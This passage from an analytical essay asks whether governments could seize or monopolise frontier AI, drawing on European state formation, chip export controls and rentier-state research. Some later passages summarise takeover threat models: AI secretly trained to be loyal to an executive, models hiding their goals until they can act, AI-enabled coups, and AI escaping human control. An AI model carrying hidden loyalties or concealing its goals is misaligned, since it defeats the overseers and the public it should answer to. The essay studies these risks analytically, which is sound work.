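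The Fable 5 restriction is better evidence of a state acting as a sovereign, because it affected sales to the public rather than the government's own purchases, but it is much less well documented. The evidence about the flaw and the terms on which the government relented are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials were protecting people from a dangerous product or testing the limits of their power.

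Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It left a detailed public record because it refused the government's terms and then sued. Companies that accepted the terms had no reason to publish their emails, so their concessions are harder to see. Employees of OpenAI and Google, several trade associations and 149 former judges filed briefs on Anthropic's side, which suggests that others in the industry felt exposed too, but the briefs don't show what OpenAI and Google had agreed to in private.

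The dispute also has not lasted long enough to compare with the European cases. Two years after Britain began to regulate the East India Company, nobody could have known that the government would eventually take it over. The next rulings may matter more than anything so far. If the full appeals court leaves the September decision in place, a secretary of war will be able to exclude an American supplier without evidence of hostile intent. Any company that wants military work, directly or through a contractor, would need to keep the secretary's trust, and the Pentagon would have something close to a licensing power that Congress never voted to give it.

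## Can AI capability be confiscated like an army?

US officials have so far fought over the terms on which companies supply AI and have not tried to take it away from them. If they did try, a company could easily keep a copy of its model. The French crown's officers never had this problem when they demolished castles. At Mérens in 1638, they had one pulled down within two weeks.

A government may confiscate a weapon to use it or to stop somebody else from using it. Seizing an army achieves both aims. When most of Wallenstein's colonels deserted him in 1634, Ferdinand II kept the regiments and Wallenstein lost them. With AI, a government could achieve one aim and fail at the other, because a company's capability combines files, machines and people's knowledge.

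| What the rival holds | Can officials find and count it? | Can the owner keep a copy? | What does rebuilding take? | Who must help the new owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | Yes | No | Years of work in plain sight | A garrison, or nobody if he razes it |
| Retinue or regiment | Roughly | No | Money and willing men | Officers and soldiers |
| Model weights | Only the copies they know about | Yes | A new training run, or one hidden copy | Engineers, and someone with chips |
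| Chips and data centres | Mostly | No | Scarce chips, power and time | Technicians and suppliers |
| Staff and their methods | They can count the people but not what they know | Yes, in their heads | A new team | The staff themselves |

### Weights

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot publishes the weights. Other organisations can then run and modify the model on their own computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

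No government can reliably undo such a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. The Decoder also lists benefits for users, who keep their data private, pay less, and rely on a model that no supplier can change or switch off. A government trying to confiscate the model could not change it or switch it off either.

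Weights that a company has never published are easier to seize. The government could get the model by taking over the servers and ordering executives to hand over every copy. But it could not prove that no copy remained, and it would depend on the company's staff to say where to look. The threat of prison would probably deter most people from using a hidden copy, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service that had already stolen one.

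A seized model also becomes outdated quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by someone who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the US government forcing a company to hand over an existing model. In this scenario, competitors have better models within three months, and within a year the government's copy risks falling behind what capable hobbyists can run at home. The government then demands the latest model, but it refuses some military and surveillance tasks because the company trained it to.

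A confiscated model may not do what its new owner wants, so it is more like a captured garrison than a captured castle. A government that held the weights could try to retrain the model, but only if it had people who knew how.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the part of AI most like a castle, because two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once and a large data centre is almost impossible to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, because a building that gets rid of more heat can power more chips. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and a plume of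 water vapour suggested that some of the buildings were already running.

They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The wide range shows that outsiders can find such a site much more easily than they can count what it contains. National totals are even harder to estimate. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China, yet *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. A government could count chips much more easily at home, where it can demand invoices and electricity records.

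Controlling chips limits what anyone can do with copied weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading a 2.8-terabyte model takes 35 of them. 81,000 H100s have enough memory for about 2,300 copies, while a thief with 35 could load only one. Moonshot had the weights of K3 from the start and still ran short of chips. Krywko reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the model.

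Chips are also scarce and unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The US government could therefore do a great deal to control frontier AI by controlling chips on its own soil.

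A government that seized every AI chip in the country would have to keep buying new ones to maintain its share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, the world's total would double at roughly the same pace, and a government that bought no more chips would see its share halve in about nine months. Captured castles did not lose their military value this way until cannon improved.

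### The US rule on remote access

The United States already uses chip controls to slow developers it cannot physically reach. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009, which held that renting out computing power was not an export. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere outside the United States (Quartz, 2026). Even so, a Chinese company could still run its work in a Malaysian data centre owned by someone else.

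ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives a second-hand estimate, based on the *South China Morning Post*, that China had remote access to foreign computing equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026. That would be twelve times the estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule so that nobody could use data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

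- Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers.
- Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles.
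- Data centres that share work as a single system count as one.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

An H100 scores a little under 16,000 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is plenty to run a few copies of K3 but far too few to train a leading model. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent fewer chips than that from each of many separate data centres, but they would probably count as linked if it networked them for one training run.

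The same rule formally ended an export control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Officials had several reasons for dropping the wider set of rules that included it, among them protests from industry and allies. Still, the resulting policy regulates the machines but not the weights, roughly as one would expect from the physical differences between them.

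It is too early to know how well the rule works because existing customers can keep their access until mid-February 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. So the rule may prolong a monopoly without making it permanent.

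### Staff who can leave

A government that seized a lab's weights and chips could run its existing models, but it would need researchers to build better ones. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that confiscation would fail at this second task. Labs have no reliable recipe for a better model. A training run may disappoint for reasons that take weeks to find, and the people who can find them have not written down much of what they know. A government can hand one company's code to another, the essay says, but tacit knowledge "can't be seized and transferred". Its example is Meta, which hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up.

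The essay then describes an imaginary takeover. The government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals, and the work takes twice as long as usual because nobody works extra hours on it. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Managers reorganise their teams, investors lower their valuation of the company, and it struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government steps in with loans and takes board seats in return, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

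The scenario, which the essay presents as invented, depends on researchers having somewhere better to go. In California they can leave for a competitor, because employers there cannot enforce agreements that forbid it. But if the government merged every American lab into one project, researchers who wanted to keep doing frontier work would have to join it or move abroad, though many are rich enough to retire instead. The argument is therefore stronger against seizing one of several companies than against merging them all, although a merger would also remove the competition that made the labs fast.

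Soldiers could also choose whether to stay or leave. Wallenstein's colonels stayed with the emperor, but many of the East India Company's European troops left when the Crown took them over. A king could usually replace an infantryman within months, but according to the essay, a handful of particular researchers can determine whether a lab leads or falls to average.

This protection may not last. AI companies are trying to automate research, and the essay suggests a lab that now depends on 200 irreplaceable people could come to depend on fifteen executives. The US government has decades of experience managing defence contractors run that way. In the essay's view, the most likely long-term outcome is therefore that the government waits until the labs no longer need the people who could quit.

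### How far behind the others are

Even if a government held one lab's weights, chips and staff, other developers would keep learning how to build similar systems. The lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how fast this happens. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

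The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the measure. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different general index and found an average gap of four months since January. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Earlier in the year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The older *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and train for.

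Some of the gap may also be deliberate. Maier describes how Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. This doesn't explain Lee and Barry's figure, because they published their estimate earlier. But a developer that withholds a skill could presumably also release it.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lead of the best American developers is probably longer than three months.

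### What a fixed lag would mean

Suppose one project holds all of America's frontier AI and everyone else stays exactly three months behind. If the project gains a new ability on 1 January, others have it on 1 April. Its monopoly on each ability lasts only three months, but it can keep a monopoly on the newest abilities for as long as it keeps gaining new ones.

Whether that is enough depends on what the ability does. For hacking, a six-month head start is useful because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But weaker models can still be used to attack software that hasn't been updated. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which trails the frontier, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

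A short lead also leaves little time to stop. If the project paused for two months to fix a safety problem while others continued, its three-month lead would shrink to one month. The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed would slow the project less than a full pause, since other work could go on, but at 60 to 90 days it is nearly as long as the whole lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag grows by a day every day until the next open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If Moonshot were the only follower and released a model every six months, each about two months behind at release, its lag would range from two to eight months and average five. With a release every twelve months, the lag would range from two to fourteen months and average eight. In this simple model, cutting off Moonshot's overseas chips adds about three months to the average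 lag. The real effect could be larger, since with fewer chips each new model might also start further behind.

Secrecy might lengthen the lag further. Developers can now catch up by training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, and by hiring one another's staff. A closed national project would cut off both. But it would also have no domestic competitor pushing it to move quickly, which could shorten the lag. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so today's lag is a poor forecast of the lag behind an actual monopoly.

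### When a lead of months becomes decisive

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations* that a lead of a few months could suddenly matter far more than it does today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and their products remain fairly interchangeable while AI improves at a moderate pace. But once AI can do AI research as well as people can, each model may help build a better one much faster. The leader's systems could then be vastly more capable than its rivals', even if it is still only a few months ahead.

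A simple formula shows why. If ability doubles every *d* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's ability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the rival's. The doubling times below are invented, and ability has no natural unit, so only the pattern matters.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
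| 2 weeks | About 90 times |

Cotra expects police, auditors and armies to need AI to protect people from other AI. If one company's systems were far ahead of the rest, only its AI could provide that protection, and people might have to rely on Claude, for example, to protect them from Claude. She sees two ways the company could then threaten the state. It could sell the government AI that it had trained to be loyal to the chief executive, or it could keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons quickly.

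An AI company would most resemble an armed rival if the government depended on it for defence, as Emperor Ferdinand II depended on the army Wallenstein had organised. The company's position might even be stronger than Wallenstein's, because if it had automated its research, far fewer people would be able to desert it or refuse an order. Automation therefore makes a lab easier for an executive to misuse, even though it also makes the lab easier for a government to manage.

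Cotra repeatedly says that the argument depends on how fast the feedback is. The rival in the table is only three months behind, so it will reach the leader's present ability unless the leader does something irreversible first. New weapons need factories and tests, and better AI may need time-consuming experiments on chips. If those steps slow the leader down, three months may not be enough for it to act irreversibly. Officials could also see the data centres, although they might not understand what was happening inside them until late.

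Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level and finds it unattractive. It would be hard to arrange, and a close race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

- A company must sell to the public any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

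An outside body would have to check that companies complied with both.

The rule on sales would stop a company from secretly using AI much better than everyone else's. But it conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Customers would also still have less AI capability than the company, which would own most of the chips and could run many more copies of a model. The rule on training seems more promising, since a model that refused to help an executive break the law should also refuse to help an official break it. But it is harder to enforce, because inspectors can see what a company sells much more easily than they can find a hidden loyalty in a model's trillions of weights.

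Both proposals would set conditions on private companies, so even Cotra, who makes the best case for treating an AI company as a rival power, does not ask the state to confiscate its AI. Cotra also fears that badly trained AI systems could escape all human control. Confiscation would not solve that problem, because the government would take over the same systems.

### Subjects at home and rivals abroad

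For now, American AI companies have no troops. Their buildings, bank accounts and executives are already under the control of a state that can enforce its laws. When the government put pressure on Anthropic, the company went to court, where a fifteenth-century earl could have called his tenants to arms. Tilly's rulers had to defeat their rivals before they could reliably tax or judge them, but the US government can already do both to an AI company. The obstacles to a takeover are therefore mostly legal and organisational, and the government could achieve many of its aims by passing an ordinary law.

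The US government cannot order a foreign developer such as China's Moonshot to stop training models or to withdraw the ones it has released, just as a European king had no authority over another king's army. It can apply a kind of pressure that kings usually lacked, because its export rules cover advanced chips around the world. That pressure will weaken if China learns to make enough good chips of its own.

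Open weights also make foreign AI capability available inside the country. When the prince of Condé fought Louis XIV, he needed Spain to send him money and soldiers. An American company that lost its own models to a national project could download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and be about three months behind the public frontier. To prevent that, the government would have to ban the use of foreign models or control who in the United States could have enough chips to run them.

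## Would taxation, bureaucracy and rights follow an AI monopoly?

European rulers who disarmed their rivals also built tax offices and civil services, and a few of them ended up sharing power with an assembly. They shared it because they needed money and services from people who could refuse, not because they had disarmed their nobles. A government that took over its country's frontier AI might not follow the same path, because AI may make governments need people much less.

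### Why rulers made concessions

A concession usually came about in five steps:

1. A ruler needed something expensive, most often an army.
2. Other people had the money, or were the soldiers and officials, that he needed.
3. They could refuse to help, move away, hide their property or rebel.
4. Forcing them would have cost him more than giving them something they wanted.
5. He would need them again, so they could punish him if he broke his promise.

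The English Parliament's control over army funding after 1689 is the clearest example. Elsewhere, one of the steps failed. The French Estates-General gave up their leverage in 1439, when they agreed to a tax without conditions. In Brandenburg, the nobles could refuse the Great Elector and got privileges. The peasants paid for his army but could not refuse, and their serfdom became stricter. Supplying what a ruler wanted therefore won people rights only if they could also withhold it.

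For a long time only merchants, landowners and officers could do this. Governments came to depend on many more people when they wanted mass armies and skilled workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Tilly's later work for the claim that this dependence made states more inclusive. It adds that even some autocracies had to invest in schools and the rule of law, and that this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

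Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control citizens exercise deliberately, mainly by voting, from the influence they have because a state cannot run without them. They think the influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. AI could remove it by doing the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

### Revenue

The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so it has a strong interest in people having well-paid jobs. If AI did most of the work, much of what workers now earn would go to the owners of AI systems. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, predicts that the tax base would change in two stages. As wages shrink, governments could rely on taxing what people buy. Later, AI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use a growing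 share of its resources, so human consumption would also become a poor source of revenue.

A government could tax the AI companies' profits or the systems themselves. It would then have less reason to spend money on making its citizens productive, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. It would also lose less if citizens went on strike or stopped paying taxes.

How much the government needs consent to raise revenue depends a good deal on who owns the AI. If private companies own it, the government has to pass a tax law to get a share of the profits, and the companies can lobby against the law or threaten to move. If the government runs a single national project, it can sell the AI's services and keep the proceeds. A national project would therefore weaken the link between revenue and consent more than licensing private companies would, unless the legislature controlled the project's income.

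### Soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues argue that armed forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers and police might overthrow a government, or let someone else do it, if it treats them too badly or harms the people they come from. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. James II and Wallenstein both fell partly because their officers deserted them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes a similar argument about people who want to seize power illegally. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, so no one person ever holds all the power. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to persuade anyone. He would not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

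One of Forethought's scenarios shows how this could happen without anybody planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival country, a government hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders.

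Civil servants can also disobey, resign or tell a journalist what is going on. They have some discretion in how they apply the law, and courts or legislators can question them. Governments have an understandable reason to replace them with AI, which works around the clock and applies a policy consistently. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would also appeal to rulers because, provided that someone could control them, they would not build up power of their own or resist on grounds of conscience. French kings sought officials with these qualities for much of the seventeenth century.

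In this future, elections might go on as before. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, and anyone who wanted to check the answers would probably need another AI system. Police with good enough AI could also predict a protest and prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an untested scenario, and much of it assumes that AI can eventually do nearly all the work people do for the state.

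An invented example shows how the effects of losing these links could combine. Suppose a government needs 100 a year from taxpayers. Collecting it costs 5 if they co-operate and 45 if the government has to force them. Co-operation saves the government 40, so it should be willing to make concessions that cost it up to that much.

| Situation | Needed from taxpayers | Cost with co-operation | Cost by force | Value of co-operation |
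|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxation | 100 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| AI income supplies 80 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| AI makes force two-thirds cheaper | 100 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Taxpayers would keep some bargaining power after either change alone, but almost none after both. The example assumes that the government behaves like a seventeenth-century prince who cares only about cost and doesn't have to win elections.

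### What oil money did to governments

No government relies on AI for its income yet, but several have relied on oil. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their revenue is resource rent from abroad rather than taxes on their own people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a share of national income. After adjusting for average income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's own earlier score, he estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little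 rent.

Ross also examined how oil had this effect. Governments that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Adjusting for government spending, some of which buys political support, reduced it by 7%, and adjusting for military spending by 6%. Taxation seems to explain only a modest part of the effect. The association between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the region had led people to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but the rebels did not ask for democracy.

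Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically detectable effect on democracy when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states may therefore have been undemocratic for some other reason, such as their history before anyone found oil.

Haber and Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data they collected going back to 1800, and found no evidence that resource wealth kept countries from becoming democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight showed the expected pattern of less democracy with more resource wealth. In 19, more resource wealth went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

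Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in their reply, *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that a study of oil states alone cannot show what would have happened without the oil. If oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a democracy scale while similar countries rise from 20 to 50, the oil states have improved, but oil may still have held them back.

They also argued that oil's political effect changed in the 1970s. Before then, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One estimate puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

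The nationalisation of oil is the closest parallel to a government taking over its country's AI companies. The oil was much the same before and after nationalisation, but rulers had far more freedom once they received the money themselves. But world oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments would have become richer even with their old share. Andersen and Ross accept that they cannot prove nationalisation made the difference.

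Their estimates are also modest. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 with 1980 as the dividing year, and by 4.7 points with 1984. They think both figures are too low because oil mainly affects autocracies and the figures are averages that include democracies.

If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in this period anyway, but after fifteen years these countries' democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy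 protests became more common, as the theory predicts.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Ross (2013), reviewing the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, nevertheless found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. The studies of nationalisation and declining production support his conclusion.

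Oil states can also treat people well without giving them power. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that countries that discovered major resources after 1950 became richer and better educated, and fewer of their infants died, but their democratic institutions got worse. A government with a domestic AI monopoly could similarly pay every citizen a generous income. The payments would make people better off but would not give them a way to make the government keep paying.

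### How far AI income resembles oil

Like oil, AI can produce a great deal of income from a few sites with few workers. A government can guard a data centre about as easily as an oil terminal. But the comparison fails in several ways, some of which make AI look less dangerous than oil and others more dangerous.

Oil states sell most of their oil to foreigners. AI companies also sell to businesses and households in their own country, so their income depends partly on that country's economy. If people lost their wages and nothing replaced them, the companies would lose many of these customers. This gives the government a reason to keep money circulating, though it could circulate mostly among companies.

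AI capability also loses its value quickly, while oil stays valuable even when others have it. As long as free models are only a few months behind, a company or government can't charge much for last year's model. A government could keep prices high by preventing rivals from getting chips, which is another way monopoly would make AI more like oil, but it would still need to keep investing to stay ahead. Oil states have some reason to prepare for needing taxpayers again, because oil fields eventually run out, but a government funded by AI might never have that reason.

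The most important difference is that oil replaces only taxpayers, while AI could eventually replace soldiers too. Saudi Arabia's rulers still need soldiers, police and clerks, whom they have to pay and keep loyal. Ross found that oil wealth was associated with higher military spending but not with a larger share of workers in the armed forces, so oil helped rulers buy loyalty but did not stop them from depending on people. Oil states are therefore evidence only about the second row of the invented example, and nobody has yet observed the situation in the last row.

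### Existing democracies

Unlike the French in 1439, citizens of a country with elections, courts and a free press already have the right to vote, and a president who wanted to take it away would have to break the law in public. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, provide some of the best evidence that this difference matters. They studied 131 countries from 1962 to 2009 and measured unexpected income by changes in the world price of each country's main export commodity. Most governments can't influence these prices, so politics is unlikely to have caused the changes in income.

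Higher prices had no detectable effect on democracies. They made autocracies more autocratic, especially weak ones, where the ruler had not yet secured his position. In Kazakhstan, for example, the price of oil roughly doubled in three years. In 2002 the president brought in strict rules for political parties, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

Caselli and Tesei report that a 10% price rise lowers a weak autocracy's score by 1.65 points in the long run, on a scale from −10 to 10. That seems too large for a single rise. Their coefficients imply that one 10% rise would lower the score by about a tenth of a point, and that the score would fall by 1.65 points only if the price kept rising by 10% every year. The contrast between democracies and autocracies does not depend on this figure.

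*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It compares each of twelve countries that found oil with similar countries that had not. In the long run, oil harmed democracy in most of the twelve, but not in those that were highly democratic before the discovery. Masi, writing with other co-authors, argues that limits on the executive also affect taxation, because a ruler who cannot spend resource money as he likes has less reason to let the tax system decay.

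These results are encouraging for the United States, but rich democracies have relied only moderately on oil money. In Ross's list of oil-reliant states, which mostly uses figures for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of national income in Norway and 46% in Kuwait. Norway also kept taxing its people and still needed them as workers and soldiers. Caselli and Tesei repeated their test with only the countries that relied most on their main commodity, and again found no harm to democracies. But AI might make a democracy less dependent on its people than any established democracy has been so far.

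Pensioners are a better reason for hope. Most do no paid work and will never fight in a war, yet politicians in democracies are very careful not to upset them, because they vote. This counts against the claim that people have influence only while the state needs their labour. Votes can protect people who are not economically useful, but only while those in power hold honest elections and leave office when they lose. Today, a president who tried to stay after losing would need many people's help, and some would probably refuse. If AI could do the jobs of those helpers, citizens would need another way to enforce the election result.

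### Suppliers and investors

A government with an AI monopoly would still depend on others for resources. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and constant investment, and a domestic project would probably have to buy its chips abroad. Those suppliers could refuse, as Amsterdam's lenders could refuse the States of Holland, so the government might still have to bargain for resources.

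Whether ordinary people would benefit from a government's reliance on suppliers depends on who the suppliers are and what they want. A government that relies on a dozen companies and two foreign allies has good reason to please them, but they might demand low taxes, military protection and a guaranteed market. The government may end up granting privileges to those few suppliers, as the Great Elector did to the Brandenburg nobles he depended on.

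Pension funds and small shareholders also invest in technology, which spreads the bargaining power a little. But millions of scattered investors would find it hard to act together, and a government that owned the project would not need them if it could pay for new chips out of AI income. The suppliers would also lose power if the government built its own chip factories or if AI made factories easier to build and run. This reply is therefore strongest in the early years of a monopoly.

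### Training AI to obey the law

Developers could try to build the missing restraint into the machines. A soldier who refuses an illegal order restrains a ruler, and so would a robot that refused one. The robot might be more reliable, since it couldn't be frightened or won over with a promotion. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, and that systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into their successors. It also recommends that independent groups test whether the systems behave this way.

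The training would have to say plainly that the law comes before any person, including the head of state, and specify who decides what the law is. Even judges can find that hard to decide, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic showed. A robot that waited for the courts could be useless in an emergency, but one that accepted its commander's view of the law would offer little protection.

A law-abiding machine would also carry out an unjust law. The officials who enforced Ireland's laws against Catholics were obeying their government. Human officials sometimes soften a bad law or enforce it slowly. If machines applied it exactly, it would matter more who could change the law and how easily.

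Somebody also has to check how the AI is trained. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its goal until it has a chance to act on it. Forethought fears that an executive who had replaced his staff with AI could order one generation of models to make the next secretly loyal to him. A government takeover would not remove this danger, because the official in charge could give the same order.

Forethought suggests buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. A domestic AI monopoly would rule out the first measure, because it leaves only one supplier, but not the second. Forethought recommends against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. The safeguards would work best if the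 legislature, the courts and rival agencies could each see what was happening and refuse to co-operate.

### Which consequences would still follow

Several consequences of European state formation would probably recur, because their causes remain. A government that licenses or owns frontier AI has to know who has chips and how they use them, just as a government that taxed beer had to know who was brewing it. It would need inspectors, registers and a permanent office to run them, and the main bills before Congress would create such an office. The office might employ far fewer people than the eighteenth-century British excise, since AI could do much of the checking.

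Secrecy would probably increase too. To protect its model weights, a project would have good reason to restrict who could enter its buildings or talk about its work. The same rules would make it harder for legislators and journalists to find out what officials were using the AI for.

Taxation is less certain. European rulers built large tax systems because they had no other way to pay for their armies. If AI companies remain private and many people keep their jobs, governments will still tax wages and spending, and may add taxes on AI profits. If one government project earns most of the money, broad taxes could shrink, along with the votes and debates that go with them. Some people would welcome this at first, as citizens of oil states generally welcome low taxes.

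There is less reason to expect new rights than new taxes or bureaucracy. Rulers granted rights to people who could withhold something the rulers needed, such as taxes or military service, and AI could let a government ignore most people's refusal with little consequence. This would happen only if AI replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which a monopoly would not do by itself. If using AI still required large numbers of willing people, citizens could bargain much as they do now, even with a government that owned all of their country's frontier models.
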